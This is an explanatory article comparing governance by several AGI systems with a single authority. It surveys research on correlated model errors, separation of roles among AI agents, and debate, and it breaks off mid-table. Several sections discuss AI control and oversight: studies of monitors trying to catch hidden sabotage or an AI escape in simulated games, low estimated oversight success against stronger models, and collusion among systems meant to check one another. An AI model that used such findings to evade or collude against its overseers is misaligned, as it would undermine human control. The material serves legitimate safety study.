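# Governing through several AGI systems instead of one: the proposal and its main objections

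## What does it mean to govern through several AGI systems?

An AGI federation is a proposed arrangement in which several very capable AI systems operate under common rules and none has the final say. The systems might check one another's plans, bargain on behalf of different groups of people, or act as auditors and courts. Supporters offer it as an alternative to a single dominant AI system or a single project to build one. Its terms come from both AI research and political theory, and some mean less or more than they seem to.

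Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual task that people can do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at any task that humans can routinely perform, and small differences like this can lead two people to disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it should serve want or would endorse. A capable system can still be badly aligned, for example if it shortens a hospital's waiting list by removing patients without treating them.

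The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposite arrangement a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower would all qualify. A multipolar world, by contrast, has several centres of power, none able to dominate the rest.

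Bostrom writes that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does, so it need not be one giant AI. He also counts a universal moral code that enforces itself. An AGI federation could therefore be a singleton if its rules covered the whole world and nobody could escape their enforcement. It would then be a single top authority with many systems inside it. A federation that covered only some of the world's AGIs, or that members could leave at will, would keep the world multipolar. Whether to have one AI system or several is therefore a separate choice from whether to have one top authority or several.

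### Having several AGIs, governing them, and governing with them

Several AGIs could exist without anyone planning it. Rival firms and states would each train their own, and the systems would interact through markets, messages and shared software. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence may first appear across a network of less capable agents with complementary skills, which they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Neither situation would be a form of government. AGIs that merely coexist might restrain one another, fight, or make deals with one another at people's expense.

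Human institutions could also govern several AGIs, through licences, treaties, courts and inspectors. Much of the policy debate is about this. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares an international project with regulated private enterprise and with a global project led by the United Nations. It tentatively favours the international project, partly because a monopoly on AGI development could reduce racing, but concedes that centralisation could lead to abuse of power. Under any of these options, people and their governments govern the AI, and it makes little difference how many AGIs there are.

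The more unusual idea is that AGIs should do part of the governing themselves. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the clearest examples in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. In one, an AI system at a labour department audits a company's hiring algorithm to see whether it screens out one group more than another. In the other, an AI system in the judicial branch evaluates whether risk assessments by the executive branch's AI meet constitutional standards. They think a financial regulator that relies on business graduates with spreadsheets has no hope of catching collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms. Under their proposal, people keep roles throughout these institutions, and no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, regulates itself.

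Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, goes further in a forum proposal for a "Gardener Federation", which treats AI systems as constitutional participants. A registered system could submit a proof that an order breaks the system's registered commitments, which would force a review. The system would have no vote or veto. Assis admits that large language models cannot honestly produce formal proofs of this kind. He also admits that the scheme cannot be deployed today, because its limits on capture would restrict the actors best able to build it.

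In an AGI federation, AGIs must do some of the governing. A federation also requires a world with several AGIs, and nearly every version keeps human institutions alongside them, so these ideas are easily confused. But an argument for one doesn't support the others. A forecast that many AGIs will exist gives no reason to expect them to govern well, and a regulator's success with five AI companies would be little evidence that the companies' systems could police each other.

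### What "federated" means

"Federated" now has a fairly exact meaning when applied to today's AI agents. An AI agent here is a language model with software that lets it plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments of such agents into three tiers according to the minimum common governance that binds any two agents when they interact.

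| Tier | Who governs | Where trust comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | A company's internal help-desk agents |
| Federated | Several organisations govern their own agents under one shared framework | The framework vouches for participants | Different contributors' coding agents at work on one open-source project |
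| Open | Nobody has central authority | Agents verify one another, or trust is absent | Personal agents that deal with unknown services on the internet |

The shared framework in the federated tier has two parts. An agreement states what each participant owes the others, how they settle disputes and who is liable. Common infrastructure carries the messages, establishes identities and monitors what happens. Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a framework for both countries.

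Reid and colleagues use "polycentric" for governance that can develop within the open tier, rather than for a fourth tier. It develops when participants voluntarily adopt shared standards and build things like identity registries and reputation systems. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) uses the word in an older and wider sense from the study of human institutions, in which several fairly independent centres coexist, compete for members, and cooperate where it suits them. A federation can also be polycentric in this wider sense.

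The word "federated", as used for present-day agents, could mislead in two ways when applied to AGI. In the Australian scheme, organisations are the parties to the agreement and their agents only operate under it, whereas the member systems of an AGI federation would hold some of the authority. The Australian tier also includes online marketplaces with many agents, where a single company writes the rules for everyone. An AGI federation built on that pattern would leave final authority with whoever ran the platform, which is close to what its supporters want to avoid.

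### Members, values and enforcement

Any scheme for governing through several AGI systems has to specify which systems are members, whose values each one represents, and who enforces the rules. Proposals that sound alike can differ greatly on these points.

Membership might mean one AGI for each state, each company, or each branch of a government. Evans and colleagues put humans and AI agents into the same institutions, in different roles. Counting the members is difficult because ten copies of one model, even if each represents a different state, may amount to considerably fewer than ten independent members. Tomašev and colleagues point out that digital agents may be copies of a single base model, which makes it easier for them to coordinate. Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw can then repeat identically across a whole population.

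The main divide over values is whether a member system takes them from its office or from a constituency. The government systems that Evans and colleagues imagine have values suited to their office, such as transparency, equity and due process. A member system might instead act for a constituency, meaning the people, state, firm or community it represents, roughly as a lawyer acts for a client. Somebody still has to state or train in what the system should pursue, including in cases nobody foresaw, a task known as value specification. Where constituencies disagree, the federation also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns conflicting preferences or judgements into one decision. A representative's goals may also differ from those of its constituents, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues build their whole model on that possibility.

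The designs differ most in their enforcement mechanisms. *Institutional AI* (2026) assumes that once agents can act strategically, alignment cannot depend on what happens inside them. It proposes public documents that declare what is forbidden, "oracles" that detect violations, controllers that impose consequences, and logs that record every such event in entries nobody can alter or delete. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues study a much simpler sanction, which lets members leave if they find that their representative has exploited them. Assis relies on cryptography. In an emergency, one office-holder would receive a digital key to operational authority, and the key would destroy itself after 72 hours.

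Together, these people, institutions and pieces of software can be called the enforcement layer. If a member can switch the layer off, the common rules don't bind that member. But if the layer is stronger than all the members together, whoever controls it holds the power that the federation was supposed to divide.

### From Minsky to the present

The idea is older than the current generation of AI. In a footnote to his essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, K. Eric Drexler, best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, recalls a conversation around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky had told *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers got control, people might never get it back. As Drexler remembers it, Minsky urged him to publish a way round this problem, though Drexler did not do so for many years. The solution was to engineer checks and balances among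 several diverse AI systems that nobody trusts individually and that do not cooperate with each other.

Bostrom's 2005 note, based on informal remarks from 2002, introduced what became the standard term for a world governed by a single agency, a "singleton". He thought Earth-originating intelligent life would more likely than not form one eventually. If so, a world of several AGIs could be temporary.

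*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) sets out the rival picture at book length, in which broad, superintelligent-level ability could come from a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones, without a unitary agent at the centre. One chapter covers how to keep superintelligent question-answering systems from colluding, and another argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". Later writers who cite Drexler in support of many interacting AGIs are therefore using only part of his argument, since he wanted the checks and balances but doubted that anyone needed the AGIs.

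Interest grew at the end of 2025. Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, criticized most alignment methods for assuming one powerful system, and described the safety of a large network of agents as closer to "system governance" than to the alignment of a single agent. *Institutional AI* followed in January 2026, with a companion study that tested its monitors and sanctions on AI agents in simulated markets. The essay by Evans and colleagues came out in March, the Australian classification in August and *The Delegation Dilemma* in October. Minsky and Drexler could only reason about systems that check each other, but researchers can now observe a few dozen AI agents interacting in a game.

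### Where the evidence comes from

No AGI federation exists. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted said that in mid-2026 organisations had plenty of AI agents but seldom connected even these by design. Predictions about whether a federation would work have to rely on theory, human institutions, and experiments on existing AI agents.

*The Delegation Dilemma* uses all of these and gives a fair idea of how useful each is. Its theoretical part concerns groups that share a cost and hand their decisions to a leader. Suppose the cost is 100 per round, split equally. In a group of five, everyone pays 20, and if one member leaves, the remaining four pay 25. In a group of twenty, everyone pays 5, and one departure raises that to about 5.26. The leader of the larger group loses little when one member leaves, and so has more reason to exploit a member. With a fixed cost *κ* and *m* members, one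 departure raises the leader's share by *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round, which shrinks quickly as the group grows. Beyond a certain size, the threat of individual exit no longer deters the leader from exploiting members. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that nobody replaces the member who left, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, legal sanctions or a collective walkout could keep larger groups accountable.

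Some human evidence comes from experiments by Chávez and colleagues with members of Chilean fisheries. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers frequently formed one all-inclusive coalition. In fully decentralised settings without monitoring, they formed many more, much smaller groups. Unlike simulations, human cases like this involve real people and real stakes. But AI agents lack some of what makes human institutions work. Reid and colleagues observe that agents act faster than a person can intervene, that their identities are transient, and that the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter them.

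In ten simulations, each with thirty language-model agents, several competing centres repeatedly formed but did not last. Power concentrated, leaders exploited their members, members left, and new groups formed. This is direct evidence about AI systems, which nobody had in 1990 or 2005. However, these agents were splitting a fee, and an AGI acting for a country would have far more to gain by breaking the rules.

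## Why might several systems serve people better than one?

Supporters of an AGI federation doubt that anyone can build a single system that is safe to trust with everything. They expect every system to have faults, and would rather arrange several so that no single fault is fatal. They also argue that no single owner could rule through such an arrangement, that rivals would catch each other's errors, that different communities could keep different values, and that people could leave a provider that served them badly. Much of this depends on how different the systems are, and researchers can already measure such differences between today's language models.

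### Voluntary cooperation with checks

The fullest statement of the case is *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), a simplified update of a book that Allison Duettmann wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. Its chapter on AI, the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, argues that civilization is already a superintelligence in a loose sense, because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. On this view, civilization also serves human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, which leaves each party better off by its own standards. The chapter concludes that new AI systems should join this arrangement instead of replacing it.

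The proposal for how the systems would work together draws partly on computing. The seL4 operating system has a small core that enforces a few simple rules, under which specialised programs send each other requests. The core does not need the programs' specialised knowledge. AI systems with different goals would similarly trade, make requests and refuse them within a fixed framework. The Foresight Institute expects each system to support the framework as long as it is small compared with the rest combined, because it would gain more from the others' work than from wrecking the rules. A system that could do everything for itself would have much less reason to cooperate.

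This framework also avoids having to settle what is good for humanity, a question philosophers have always disagreed about. Whoever builds a single ruling system has to answer it. Under the framework, one community could have its AI run religious schools and another could have its AI run secular ones, without anyone having to decide which is better. Some agreement is still necessary where one community's choices endanger another, for example over research on dangerous viruses.

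The political model is the United States Constitution. The framers limited officials' powers and set institutions against one another, mainly to prevent tyranny rather than to find the best possible government. The Foresight Institute considers the resulting slowness worthwhile: "Friction is a feature, not a bug." A federation of AGI systems built on this principle would give up some good decisions to avoid the worst ones.

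The chapter concedes that social stability depends a good deal on people feeling shame and being fairly bad at hiding their motives. AI systems may feel no shame and may be better at hiding their motives. Voluntary exchange also most benefits those who have something to offer, and it is unclear what people could offer if AI systems could do all valuable work better and more cheaply.

### No single owner, and somewhere else to go

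A single AGI could be dangerous even if it were perfectly obedient, because of the power it would give to whoever commands it. In the discussion of his essay *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) responded to the suggestion that AGIs aligned with one person could pool their resources and spend less effort on coordination. He objected that this would amount to making that person a dictator, and that nobody would know whether an AGI was aligned before giving it everything.

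Several AGI systems under separate control would make a coup harder. *How to make the future better* recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one provider, that several branches of government oversee it, and that developers disclose enough for outsiders to notice trouble. A general attempting a coup would then need the help of systems from different companies, any of which might refuse or report the order. This argument holds even if the systems are no wiser than a single system would be, as long as nobody can quietly gain control of all of them.

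Providers are supposed to treat customers well because customers can leave. If a city's AI administrator treats residents badly, they could switch to another, much as customers change banks. But the fee-sharing model in *The Delegation Dilemma* shows that a leader loses little when one member leaves a large group. Leaving also helps only if the alternative behaves differently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random, around 20% got none. Some of that overlap is reasonable, since accurate models should agree about a weak candidate. But when one model wrongly rejected an applicant,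 the others would often have done the same, and citizens who switch from one AGI to another could face the same problem.

### What redundancy is worth

When several AI systems check the same decision, one system's mistake need not be fatal, because the others may catch it. Suppose three systems review plans for changes to a power grid, and each misses a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is one hundredth of the probability for a single reviewer.

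Now suppose that a shared cause, such as an error in a textbook they all learned from, makes all three reviewers miss together 5% of the time. Each reviewer still misses 10% of faults overall. In the other 95% of cases, each misses independently with probability *q*, where 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* is about 0.053. The probability that all three miss is 0.05 + 0.95*q*³, or about 5%, which is fifty times the figure for independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 5% if the shared cause affects them too.

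Reviewers also raise false alarms. If three reviewers each independently object to 10% of sound plans, and any one of them can block a plan, together they block about 27% of sound plans (1 − 0.9³). Requiring two objections prevents most of these mistaken blocks but lets more faults through.

| Arrangement | Faults missed if misses are independent | Faults missed with the shared cause | Sound plans stopped |
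|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three, any one can block | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27% |
| Three, two must object | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Ten, any one can block | almost 0% | 5.0% | 65% |

The last column assumes that false alarms are independent. With the shared cause, letting any one of the three reviewers veto a plan, instead of requiring two objections, reduces missed faults only from 5.8% to 5.0% but stops nearly ten times as many sound plans. That tradeoff might make sense for a plan that could kill millions of people but not for routine software updates.

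Real errors are seldom entirely shared or entirely separate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this partial overlap by giving each model *j* a score *Z*ⱼ = √*ρ* *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) *ξ*ⱼ, where *U* is a random factor common to every model and *ξ*ⱼ is random noise specific to that model. A model makes an error when its score crosses a threshold that depends on its accuracy. Errors are independent when *ρ* is 0, and models with the same accuracy always fail together when *ρ* is 1. The value of extra reviewers therefore depends heavily on *ρ*, and people who choose the members of a federation would need to measure it.

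### How often language models make the same mistakes

Today's language models are far from independent, according to measurements made since 2025. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers would not count as similarity. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

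If *N* estimates have equal variance and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is about as informative as the average of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. At that correlation, thirty estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.59, or about 1.7.

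AI forecasts are no more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. A council of AGIs with errors this correlated would offer much less variety of judgement than a council of the same number of people.

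Shared errors also make an AI system a poor critic of systems like itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice test, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. Deliberate collusion would be a further problem.

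Taking each member system from a different company is probably a partial remedy. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studied models that interpret images and text, found an average correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. But the 17 models together were still statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), company names are weak evidence of independence because developers train on overlapping public data, adapt common base models, and test against the same benchmarks.

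*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that an auditor from Google's Gemma family shared no fewer errors with a Qwen judge than other Qwen models did. The largest gain came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with one that was decisive. The experiment compared only six arrangements, so this is a hint at most, but it suggests choosing member systems by testing which mistakes they make, since their model family may reveal little about that.

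The most encouraging results come from software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently, and found that they do not. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), with 48 programs written by AI agents using models from several companies. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers tested them all on the same million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. The worst group of three failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

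Supporters of several systems hope for roughly what happens when two adequate programs outvote a very bad one. But voting couldn't remove mistakes that most of a group shared. Many programs made the same geometrical error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the instructions. Members of an AGI federation would all read the same rules, so an ambiguous rule could mislead most of them at once.

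Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was 24%. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits. This is a problem for a federation, because people would rely on its checks most in unprecedented situations.

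A group can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models gave the right answer to 84.3% of questions, while the best single model managed 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them. A federation could use more of these answers if a system that disagreed with all the others could prove it was right. A system could prove that software has a bug by letting the others reproduce it, but it could hardly prove a prediction about how a new welfare policy will turn out.

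Nobody knows whether more capable systems will be more alike. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that better models made more similar mistakes, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The first two findings come largely from multiple-choice tests and the third from code. Faulty tests can also make models' mistakes look more similar than they are. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed 160 of more than 12,000 questions, but some of the near-unanimous "errors" were flaws in the test. Such flaws are unlikely to explain most of the correlation, since removing suspect items from the Fermi problems changed the average error by only about 5%.

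On present evidence, using several systems gives useful protection against a fault that only one of them has, but little against a mistake they all inherited. These experiments concern factual and technical errors, so they don't show whether models differ more in their values.

### The case for a single authority

Bostrom makes the best-known argument for the other side, that a singleton could solve coordination problems that several independent powers might not. In an arms race, each power might prefer that everyone stop, but none can safely stop first, and the race is expensive even if no war follows. Similarly, he argues, rival space colonists could waste resources rushing to arrive first. A singleton could prevent both races, as well as extreme inequality, because nobody would be able to defy its rules.

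*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) extends this to competition over very long periods. The beings who spread most successfully might be those who give up leisure, art or even conscious experience to work and reproduce faster. This could happen without anyone choosing it. Bostrom argues that if evolution tends in such a direction, only a singleton could prevent a long-term disaster. He says there is no strong reason to think that evolution does or does not tend that way.

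In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi accepts much of the worry about competition. He points out that major changes such as the rise of agriculture came from competitive pressure, not from anyone's choice. A world government could stop such pressure, but he argues that in principle so could strong cooperation among several powers, or weapons and technologies that favour defence so strongly that nobody needs to keep up with a rival. A federation would have to provide one of these to match what a singleton offers.

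The main reply to Bostrom is that nothing outside a singleton can correct it. When one of several powers adopts a bad policy, people can compare it with its neighbours, copy what works elsewhere, or leave. Under a single world authority, they have none of these options. The economist Robin Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* whether global governance would decay the way empires, firms, legal systems and heavily regulated industries tend to. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he considers a worse possibility, a world government that functions very well but pursues bad values. Decay might weaken such a government, but competence would help it last.

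Hanson's examples are human institutions, so they offer only limited evidence about AI. A single AI authority could run experiments in different regions, or have copies of itself criticise its plans. Evans and colleagues report that some reasoning models already produce something like a debate within their chain of thought, and that encouraging this improves their accuracy. But the authority could decide to stop criticising itself. Its internal critics would also probably share many of its errors, since even models from different companies fail in similar ways.

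Trying to create a singleton could provoke a war. The Foresight Institute argues that if a state believes a rival will soon have an AGI able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. The state's belief is enough to create this danger, even if such an AGI is impossible. The objection is stronger against a singleton that one country or company tries to create alone than against an authority that the major powers set up together, perhaps through a single international AGI project.

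A federation could try to combine the advantages of one system and of several by setting binding rules on the few matters where a race would be disastrous, such as new weapons, and leaving everything else to its members. On those matters, though, a worldwide federation would itself be a singleton, so a mistake in its rules would affect every member, and there would be no outsider to correct it.

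## How would AI systems with separate roles check one another?

Several AI systems can do the same job and compare answers, or each can have a different job, so that the system that writes a plan is not the one that approves it or reports on how it went. Companies and governments already divide work this way. Most, for example, don't let the same employee pay the bills and audit the accounts, because that person could hide a theft. Designs that apply this idea to AI differ in how long the roles last and in how many decisions people make themselves.

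### Drexler's agency architecture

Drexler's design, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls the "AI Agency Architecture", divides a large project into four stages: propose, choose, execute and oversee. Several AI models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's. People then choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents execute the plan in small steps, and compete to deliver reliable results on budget and on time. Other systems oversee the work by monitoring spending, milestones and legal compliance, and report to people, who can change the plan.

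Drexler thinks dividing roles among AI systems could be safe even if nobody can trust the individual systems. His essay on what he calls open agencies contrasts this arrangement with a single agent that has its own goals, plans in private and then acts on those plans. In his design, a planning model receives its goal as an instruction, and most of its output is discarded. It has to write out its plans because other systems must follow them, and people can reject a poorly explained plan. The agents that act have deadlines and budgets, so they have little reason to seek more power than the task requires. Drexler's later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds that a sensible plan provides for its own revision, so changing course is part of the task rather than something for the systems to resist.

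The four stages are roles, and Drexler notes that one very capable model could fill all of them. That would make the design easier to build, but copies of one model would tend to miss the same faults.

### A vaccine programme in four stages

Suppose a government wants to vaccinate 40 million people against a new respiratory virus within a year. It gives five planning systems the same instructions, budget and deadline. One proposes starting with the oldest people, who are most likely to die, and another with schoolchildren, who spread the virus fastest. A third proposes a vaccine that must stay at −70°C, but its plan fails immediately when a rival system points out that most rural clinics have no freezers that cold. The systems would probably miss a mistake in the government's instructions, though. If the government asked for as many doses as possible, all five plans might favour cities, where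 people are easy to reach, and no system reviewing them would have a reason to call this a fault.

Ministers now have to choose a vaccination plan. One advisory system supports vaccinating schoolchildren first, and another objects that the vaccine's trial included only 200 children. Ministers can check this by looking at the trial. A disagreement about how fast the virus will spread next winter would be harder to settle, and ministers might simply believe whichever system argues better. A bad plan could also pass because no system asked the right question.

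To execute the plan, one agent buys doses, another arranges refrigerated transport and a third books appointments. The purchasing agent can't exceed its budget or control the transport, so a fault in it does limited damage. If suppliers can't deliver by March, the purchasing agent reports this and ministers reconsider. But if the plan sends doses to the wrong places, the programme would fail even if every agent did its step perfectly.

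The overseeing systems compare payments with deliveries, and vaccination records with hospital records. Suppose the vaccine causes heart inflammation in one of every 5,000 young men. There would be about two cases among the first 10,000 young men vaccinated, which could easily look like chance. There would be about 200 among the first million, and ministers could then stop giving the vaccine to young men, but they couldn't undo the doses already given. A harm that took ten years to appear would pass through all four stages undetected.

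A reader's comment on *the open agency model* makes a broader objection, that a system of well-behaved parts can still move in a direction nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. For example, if the government kept rehiring the agents that finished on schedule, it might end up with agents that skip remote villages, even if none of them had a hidden goal. The overseeing systems would catch this only if someone had told them to check who was missing out as well as whether the work was on schedule.

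### Public auditors with assigned values

Drexler's roles can end with the project, whereas Evans and colleagues propose lasting ones, modelled on the branches of a government. They compare the usual way of training AI, in which people correct a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. An AI auditor would likewise have a defined role that stayed the same when a newer model took over.

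In the vaccine programme, the health ministry's system might decide which regions get doses first. A system at the national audit office, with transparency as its assigned value, could check whether those decisions followed the published criteria. A system in the courts, with due process as its value, could check whether people refused a dose had a fair way to appeal. Private systems would also check public ones, so a manufacturer's system could challenge the ministry's safety findings. Because these systems have different values, one may object to something another would ignore.

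Some audits of this kind don't require a very capable auditor. The labour department's system could check a company's hiring algorithm, for example, by sending it thousands of pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex and counting how often the results differ. The system would not have to understand how the algorithm works. But the department would need the legal power to run the test, and some way to know that the company uses the same algorithm on real applicants. Evans and colleagues offer no procedure for this, or for deciding who prevails when two auditors disagree. They set out the idea in a few pages and report no test of it.

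### Separation of powers for AI agents

A more detailed mechanism comes from Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. A "logic monopoly" is Ruan's term for an agent that plans, acts and evaluates its own work. To prevent this, the design splits every task among three branches:

- **Legislation** sets the goal and limits of the task, and writes them into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can quietly alter.
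- **Execution** does the work inside secure hardware that can prove which program it ran.
- **Adjudication** checks the output before anyone receives it and before any irreversible action. It can refer problems to a "Judicial DAO", a kind of court that operates through blockchain rules.

If the vaccine programme used this design, a contract could cap the price of a dose, and an adjudicating system could compare the invoice with the delivery records before any payment. Rules about prices and deliveries are fairly easy to write as code, but a rule that puts the people in most need first is much harder. Secure hardware can prove which program ranked the patients, but it can't prove that the ranking was fair.

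Ruan's paper has not been peer reviewed, and its only demonstration is a worked example, on paper, of banks settling payments across borders. The paper comes from the NetX Foundation, and the scheme would run on a digital token called $NETX, so the foundation has an interest in its adoption. Ruan concedes that the scheme needs more theory about why everyone involved should accept the court's decisions. For now, the paper is useful mainly as a list of the parts that a separation of powers among AI agents might need.

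### Would one integrated system do better?

A company that lets one AI system plan, act and check its own work avoids the delay and expense of passing messages between several systems. If combining the roles makes systems perform much better, competitors will do the same, and separate roles may survive only where the law requires them. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be best for narrow tasks that need quick decisions, such as driving a car. For large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, he opposes merging planning, decisions and auditing into one process: "The costs would be high, and any gains in simplicity would be illusory."

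Experiments with current agents partly support him. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and type of task, giving teams and single agents the same tools and computing budget. The teams did 0.3% worse on average, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator averaged 63%, compared with 35% for single agents, because one agent could study company filings while another read the news. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, teams organised the same way scored 28%, while single agents scored 57%.

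In a vaccine programme, several systems could compare candidate vaccines at the same time. But moving one batch from factory to clinic is a sequence of steps, and splitting it among many agents might only add confusion.

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already scored above 45%. If that pattern holds, dividing the work will help less as models improve, and the pressure to combine roles in one system will grow. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5, are more than a year old, so the experiment is worth repeating with newer ones.

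Central checking also limited errors in the experiment. Agents that worked separately and pooled their results amplified mistakes by an estimated factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work first. An AGI federation would have to get this benefit without giving the coordinator final authority.

These tests measured whether teams finished their tasks, not whether they stopped dangerous plans. A government might accept a slower vaccine programme to reduce the chance of disaster, but a software company racing a competitor might not accept a delay for the same reason.

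Some skeptics doubt that dividing the roles avoids the danger. Making good plans may require general intelligence, in which case the planning system is itself an AGI, with all the usual risks. A planner too limited to be dangerous may produce plans of little use. Drexler answers that a planner can't act on its own plans, and that AI critics and people examine them first. This review helps only if the reviewers can understand the plans.

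### Can auditors judge what they audit?

An auditor may lack information because the organisation under audit usually holds the records. Legal powers of inspection can help with that, but they don't help if the auditor sees everything and still can't recognise a problem. This becomes more likely as the audited system becomes more capable than its auditor.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this with four games in which an AI overseer tries to stop another AI that is usually more capable. The overseer has to find a secret killer in the party game Mafia, pick the right side in a debate, detect sabotage hidden in code, or prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated company. The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points weaker than the opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then estimated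 how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, with intermediate overseers where these would help.

The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden sabotage and 9.4% for preventing the escape. Even the debate figure is poor, since guessing between the two sides would succeed half the time. The rates fall as the overseen system gets stronger. The games are crude, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, so the exact figures are a poor guide to real audits. But the results suggest that a regulator with an old, cheap model could not reliably audit a company with the newest one. Public auditors might need systems about as capable as those they audit, and someone would then have to audit the auditors' systems too.

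### Does debate improve judgement?

Drexler's choosing stage assumes that people decide better when AI systems argue in front of them. Researchers test this by having two AI debaters defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than the debaters do. They then compare the judge's decisions with those made after hearing a single AI adviser, which argues for the wrong answer half the time.

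In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with one adviser. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a study with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why some groups started below the 50% expected from guessing.

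| Study | Judge | What the judge heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
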